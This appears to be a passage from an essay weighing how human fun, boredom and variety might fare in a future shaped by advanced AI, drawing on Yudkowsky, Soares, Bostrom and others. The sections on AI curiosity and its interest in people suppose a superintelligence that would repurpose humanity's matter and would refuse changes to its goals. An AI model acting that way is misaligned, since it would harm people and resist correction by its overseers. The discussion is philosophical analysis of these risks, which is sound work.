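Other methods give different answers. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of the best future and extinction. The bold one has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of dystopia. The method they reject strongly favours the cautious option. If they adjust the scales so that outcomes vary equally on every view, the cautious option comes out slightly ahead. If they compare the views in pairs, looking for outcomes on which both agree, the bold option comes out well ahead. Both alternatives give unbounded views more weight than the rejected method does. Moral uncertainty is a good reason to divide the future only for someone who already has grounds for thinking the stakes are roughly equal across moral views.

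### Differing tastes and bargains

The case for division is stronger when it rests on what people want. Tastes differ, and most can be satisfied with few resources by cosmic standards. MrMind's running, eating and dancing would use a negligible part of one star's output, so refusing him would save almost nothing.

Even purely selfish desires can be as hard to satisfy as the hedonist's. In a companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galactic art installations than a rival has.

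Groups with different aims could also bargain. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals may do better on average by compromising than by fighting until one side takes everything. If hedonists and pluralists had an even chance of winning such a fight, each side could expect 50 per cent of its maximum. On the earlier figures, if they instead agreed to give varied lives 40 per cent of the resources, the hedonists would get 60 per cent of their maximum and the pluralists 98 per cent. Any share for varied lives between about 7 and 50 per cent would leave both sides better off than fighting, even before counting the damage a fight would do.

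Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a more lopsided bargain, in which most people turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and a group of utilitarians gets all the other galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could make similar bargains if they cared about different places, or if some cared more than others about having resources soon.

Two groups whose values both rise in proportion to resources have much less to gain from each other. If one wants hedonium and the other wants as many wise minds as possible, an even split gives each half of what it would get from having everything, which is no better than an even chance of winning everything. They could do better by making minds that are both blissful and wise, if each group valued these minds more than half as much as its own ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would often work, because the best use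 of resources on each view is probably very specific. They compare the groups to two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods, and have no shared activity to settle on.

Bargaining can also make things worse, because groups can threaten each other. If a group cares about animals, for example, its rivals have a reason to threaten to mistreat them, or to threaten to make dolorium if the group wants hedonium. If groups carried out even a few such threats, people who weigh suffering heavily might regard most of the future's value as lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked closely into this problem, and that little has been published on it, partly because discussing threats may encourage them. They do think preventing such threats is worth a large sacrifice.

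Even without threats, a majority could ban an enjoyment that it didn't care for but a minority prized. A minority can protect itself by bargaining only if it controls something that others want. If a few people held all the power, everyone else would have nothing to offer them.

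## What advanced AI would do with human ideas of fun

People would have little to offer an AI system that could outthink and outbuild them all, so a great deal would depend on which enjoyments, if any, the system aimed to preserve. Yudkowsky wrote his essays on fun with this prospect in mind. Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky began as a precocious teenager who wanted to create superhuman AI and fill the stars with "fun and wonder". He later feared that such a system could act on a nearly complete account of human values and still preserve only one enjoyment.

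### When to stop trying new things

Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that an intelligent agent would not necessarily get bored, though many people assume it would. He accepts that an agent has to try new things to find out what works, but denies that it has to enjoy exploring or keep doing it for ever.

A choice among slot machines shows why. Suppose that each machine in an enormous casino pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, that all amounts are equally likely, and that a gambler learns what a machine pays by pulling its lever once. She has m pulls left, and the best machine she has found pays b. If she tries a new machine, she gives up b for a pull worth ½ on average, but she may find something better for the m − 1 pulls that follow. The expected benefit is (m − 1)(1 − b)²/2. This equals the cost, b − ½, when

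b = √m / (√m + 1).

She should try new machines until her best one pays at least this much, then pull that lever for the rest of the game.

| Pulls in the game | Payout at which she first stops exploring | New machines tried, on average | Share of pulls spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.909 | about 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | about 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

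In a longer game, the player tries more machines but spends a smaller share of her time trying them. She becomes less demanding as the game runs out, and with four pulls left she should settle for 0.67. Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age because they too have less time left to use what they discover.

A gambler who never played the same machine twice would average only 0.5 a pull. She wouldn't play that way to make money, but she might because she likes new machines. Yudkowsky thinks human boredom may have evolved because exploring was useful, but that people, like this gambler, now want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake.

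He and Nate Soares, a fellow AI researcher, use a similar example with levers in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They then imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use up one galaxy over a million years, trying every plausible recipe without repeating any. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. It would know that a person would find this boring, and it wouldn't care.

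The conclusion depends on what there is to find. Suppose payouts have no ceiling, and one slot machine in a hundred pays more than 10, one in ten thousand pays more than 100, and so on. In any long game, the best strategy then spends about 40 per cent of the pulls on new machines. If payouts changed over time, the gambler would have to keep checking other machines until the end. So an efficient agent might explore for a very long time if its goal always left much better options to discover. But it would explore only where it expected better payouts, so an AI whose only goal was making cheesecake would have no reason to write comic operas.

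### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, published later the same month, Yudkowsky describes three minds that each have almost all human values. The first lacks only boredom, and it uses everything within its reach to replay a single, highly optimised experience. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as though it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or lived a life full of novelty, but none of this is true. The third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the third mind is possible.

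Yudkowsky concludes that losing one value can destroy nearly everything worthwhile about the future, much as a single factor close to zero ruins a product. For a mind that replays one experience endlessly, whether this is true depends on how much value each repeat keeps. If each repeat kept 90 per cent of the value of the one before, the endless replay would be worth only ten times as much as the first occurrence, however many galaxies it filled. If each kept 100 per cent, the replay would be magnificent. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to collapse into what this discussion calls hedonium, at least once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Yudkowsky's example is therefore a good warning to people who value variety, but it can't persuade a hedonist that anything has gone wrong.

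Designers couldn't solve the problem just by telling an AI to avoid repetition. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could obey that rule with trivial changes, such as recolouring a few pixels in a level of *Super Mario Bros.* The AI also shouldn't avoid all repetition, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing. He suggests that people should seek novelty at a level between processes such as breathing, which support everything else, and general habits such as learning from evidence, which can produce endlessly different results. A person wouldn't make her life more interesting if she got bored with learning from evidence and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet message board.

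One reader offered a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with something they do only as a means to something else. This explains why players don't tire of making Mario jump. But plenty of people are bored by jobs they do only for the money, so the rule doesn't always hold.

Yudkowsky also imagines meeting aliens whose boredom differs from ours. Aliens who were harder to bore might spend their whole history on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had found. If they got bored more easily than we do, they might look at one day in one human life and have no interest in seeing more of us. Each civilisation would find the other worth visiting only if their kinds of boredom were similar. On this view, a civilisation could be very unlike ours and still be good, so long as it roughly shared our sense of what counts as new.

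### Whether an AI might have its own curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to curiosity. A person who notices an odd patch of dirt may dig there just to see what is underneath, and might find buried treasure. A mind without curiosity could learn from such cases that odd things are sometimes useful, and adopt a policy of investigating them whenever that took little effort. If it already investigated as much as was worthwhile, it would gain nothing by also enjoying the investigation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding that enjoyment to offering a shopper a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. The pill wouldn't help her shop, and might make shopping harder if she couldn't stop opening and closing the door.

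They also reject the idea that an AI would adopt human pleasures once it understood how good they feel. An AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes could correctly predict that adopting them would make it happy and that it would never want to change back. But it would refuse, because it could also predict that there would be fewer cubes. This reasoning is sound for a mind that judges every change by its present goals, and the LessWrong page says people should judge changes to themselves in the same way.

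An AI could do without curiosity, just as chess programs already play superbly without any apparent delight in winning, but it is harder to show that a real one will. People evolved to value exploring, a useful habit, for its own sake, and training might have the same effect on an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this possibility for language models. Engineers can also deliberately build a drive towards novelty into a machine, as Schmidhuber does by rewarding artificial learners for finding new patterns.

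There is little evidence about whether present systems have anything like boredom. In *Does AI Get Bored?*, Kellogg (2025) informally tested several language models and described a state he called "collapse", which he thought resembled boredom. Only some models could move from it into a state he likened to meditation, and he wasn't sure how to interpret this. His tests show at most that models can behave as a bored person might, not that they feel bored or that a more powerful system would seek variety.

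Even a curious AI might have little interest in people. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could almost certainly use our matter and energy for something it found more fascinating. It might study minds designed for the purpose, or keep a record of humanity in a file. People would then have lost their own fun, but the future might still have some value if anyone conscious enjoyed the discoveries. In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that there is significantly less than a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and an even lower chance that it would care about happy experiences.

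Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be satisfied with an AI that cared only about happiness. They would regard endless copies of the smallest brain capable of pleasure as a tragedy compared with the varied lives that could have existed. Humour might be especially easy to lose, because scientists don't agree on why it evolved, and an AI without it would have no reason to acquire it.

### Replies to the book

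Reviewers of the book have mostly questioned whether AI systems will have such strange goals. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on the EA Forum, one reviewer asks why AIs would have bizarre tastes when nearly all living things have quite ordinary ones. People like ice cream, for example, but not jet fuel. The reviewer also thinks the book barely justifies its claim that AIs will end up with the wrong values however people train them.

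The comparison with living things is weak on its own, since organisms share ancestors and need food, and an AI does neither. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people enjoy. That gives them a connection to human tastes that a thought experiment's cheesecake maximiser lacks, though a system can describe a taste accurately without sharing it. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that about two-thirds of the book tells a story that its supporters had worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008, long before such models existed. The argument's age doesn't refute it, but because of that age the book's readers need separate evidence about the systems companies now build.

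The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book proves a fair bit less than it claims, although the reviewer agrees with about half of it. The same criticism applies to the supplement's discussion of fun. Its examples refute the claim that intelligence guarantees a love of variety, but they can't show how likely training is to produce an AI that loves variety.

An AI also needn't share human enjoyments to leave room for them, just as a park keeper can look after a tennis court without playing tennis. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes Carlsmith's essay on how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be in its list of critiques of the book. If an AI reliably left people alone or followed their instructions, it might not need to be human-like at all. Human fun would then survive, but people would be responsible for deciding how much of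 the universe to use for it.

### How competition could remove play

Play could disappear even if nobody made a mistake in designing an AI. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers digital minds that can copy themselves and compete for resources. He suggests that people's fondness for humour, art, dancing and games may have spread partly because these were displays of ability, like a peacock's tail. Digital minds might prove their abilities with less effort, for example by letting others inspect them directly. Those that gave up play for constant, repetitive work could then multiply faster than the rest.

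Even a small difference in growth would be enough. Suppose two groups, workers and players, start with equal wealth. The workers reinvest everything and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the players spend some of their income on fun and grow by 4.5 per cent. After 500 years the players own about 8 per cent of the total wealth, and after 1,000 years they own less than 1 per cent.

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, minds hand over one function after another to standard modules that do the job better. As in the previous scenario, nobody sets out to abolish enjoyment, but eventually the economy is richer and more sophisticated than ever and no one in it is conscious.

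In the calculation above, the players' wealth still grows by 4.5 per cent a year, so they become poorer only relative to the workers. Falling behind would matter if the two groups were racing to claim a limited number of galaxies, or if the workers used their greater wealth to take what the players had. If property were secure, the players could keep whatever they had already claimed. They might also put off their fun until no unclaimed resources were left, provided they still wanted it by then.

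Bostrom concludes that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such an outcome. He discusses a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, which might be a world government or an AI. It could change which ways of living succeed, for example by taxing minds that do nothing but expand. This would solve the problem of competition but bring back the danger of concentrated power, since a singleton with the wrong idea of fun would have no rivals to correct it.

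### Help that leaves people nothing to do

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that even if the singleton is an AI that wants people to flourish, it could spoil their lives by helping too much. He draws on the legal principle that judges should follow earlier decisions, which makes the law predictable so that people can plan their own affairs. He thinks a powerful AI might do well to give people the same kind of stability.

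Help can be so reliable that people stop trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do. It can also be so precise that the result no longer depends on what the person does. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250, but it would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing. He compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do.

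| What you earn yourself | Your total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Your total if the AI always gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

In the last row, the second AI has given you 4,000 times as much as the first but has interfered less with your life. This is because every dollar you earned under the second AI made you a dollar richer, while under the first your work made no difference.

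Yudkowsky worries that this makes the value of a gift depend on how the AI reasoned when it chose the amount. A commenter said more simply that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. This standard is better because an AI can meet it by fixing its gifts in advance. It also applies to games. If an AI always adjusted the wind so that a particular runner won, the race would tire her as much as ever, but her running would no longer decide the result.

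An AI might get round the first problem by pretending that it wouldn't help. Yudkowsky rejects this because people may want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He prefers a world with better rules that stay the same for everyone. People could treat these rules as they treat gravity, which they learn about and design aeroplanes around rather than pray to for exceptions. *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, says that improvements should come from a good initial choice of rules rather than from pressure on individual lives.

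One reader doubted that the rules could be simple enough, because improvements that people care about, such as protection from cruelty, are much harder to define than gravity and might take intelligence to apply. People would then still be living under a mind they didn't understand. Yudkowsky replied that a judge's decisions also involve complicated reasoning, but seem simple to other people because humans think in similar ways. He conceded that a world containing minds much smarter than ours would be less predictable even in this sense. His proposal therefore works better for physical rules, such as one that nobody can die from a fall, than for rules about how people treat one another.

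### Living alongside greater minds

People may also want to matter. *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is Yudkowsky's essay on the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. The Culture's citizens are healthy, beautiful and rich, and usually live for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Artificial intelligences called Minds run their ships and cities. The citizens play complicated games, but little they do has lasting consequences, and anyone who wants something can ask a Mind for it.

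Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch so easily that the four children hardly seem needed. He asks whether people would prefer the same wealth, health and freedom without the Minds as main characters. Some readers of the essay said they would welcome greater minds. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) quotes an interview in which Banks called the Culture his "secular heaven" and said he would absolutely like to live there.

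In the novels, the citizens avoid feeling useless by helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfactory because a Mind could do the work better and faster, and because a life that is good only for rescuing others loses its point when nobody needs rescuing. One commenter hoped that people could stay useful through trade, since a country can gain by buying from a less productive one. Another replied with an example in which one unit of resources lets a Mind make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, but lets a person make only one of either. Two Minds can then make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. If a person replaces one of the Minds, the best the pair can do is 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Trade therefore doesn't make someone useful if the resources that keep her alive would produce far more elsewhere.

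Yudkowsky would rather keep superintelligences out of people's everyday lives, at least at first, and let people grow into greater minds at a comfortable pace. He would also try to build the first superintelligence without consciousness, partly because creating a new kind of conscious mind can't be undone. A reader pointed out that among six billion people, somebody would want to grow as fast as possible, so the rest would soon have a superior mind among them anyway. Yudkowsky's plan would therefore need a limit on how fast people could grow, or separate places for those who grew at different speeds.

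Another suggestion was to surround each person with new people who care little about status, so that everyone could be impressive in their own community. *Varieties of Doom* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a fictional AI called CelestAI creates friends for each uploaded human. These friends are full people, but they exist only to be perfect companions for that human. The writer supposes CelestAI does this because most people would resent watching it outdo them all day. Such friendships would be more real than those in Nozick's machine, but it seems wrong to create people just to flatter someone else.

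People can still be useful to one another after AI surpasses them. The couple in Greenberg's example wanted a wedding speech from their friend, and no Mind could have provided that. Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest for people who want to affect the course of history, and much weaker for those who mainly want to matter to their friends.

### What people would want on reflection

The Culture also shows the danger of deciding too early what people should enjoy. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* argues that the Minds must have locked in the values of those present at the Culture's founding, which would explain why the civilisation never moves on to the next stage of development. An AI that faithfully served today's tastes might lock us into them in the same way.

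Yudkowsky had proposed a way to avoid this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that works out what Fred wants will give him box B, even though he asked for box A. Yudkowsky would have the first superintelligence do something similar for humanity as a whole, by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed, but would need more agreement to do something than to hold back.

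MrMind's request to keep his simple pleasures shows that this method can go well beyond correcting mistakes. Unlike Fred, who is wrong about a box, MrMind knows what scratching an itch feels like, so more information might not change his taste. To predict that he would give up scratching, the AI would have to imagine him with a different character, and he could reasonably ask why that imaginary person should decide what he enjoys. However, the AI would still let him carry on if people, on reflection, disagreed about scratching but agreed that everyone should choose their own pleasures.

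*A free Utopia*, a LessWrong post, tries to do without a theory of fun. It proposes four laws that forbid harming others or damaging their property without permission, restricting their freedom, and plotting to have someone else do these things. MrMind would be safe under these laws. The laws would also let people make choices that a wiser version of themselves would regret, but many people would accept that risk to avoid having an AI decide for them.

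Rules of this kind don't determine how much each person should have. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on boredom compared people who can enjoy the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with those who always need a new and more complex game. Giving the first group ever more elaborate games would be wasteful, but the second group would use far more energy. The reader asked whether each group should get half. Present tastes don't settle this, because each group wants its own enjoyments, and the four laws don't cover which new minds people may create. To answer such questions, an AI would need some account of what people would agree to after thinking about them.

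It would also need to apply people's present tastes to situations they had never imagined. Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that fit our concepts badly. He supposes that ants had once been able to align humans with their interests. The ants might have asked for plenty of sugar and an undisturbed nest, without thinking to say whether a glass tank in a laboratory would do. MrMind asked to go on running with his present body. An AI that could offer him a perfect simulation of it would have to decide whether that was what he meant. It could ask him, but he might not understand the question if the option were as strange to him as a laboratory is to an ant.
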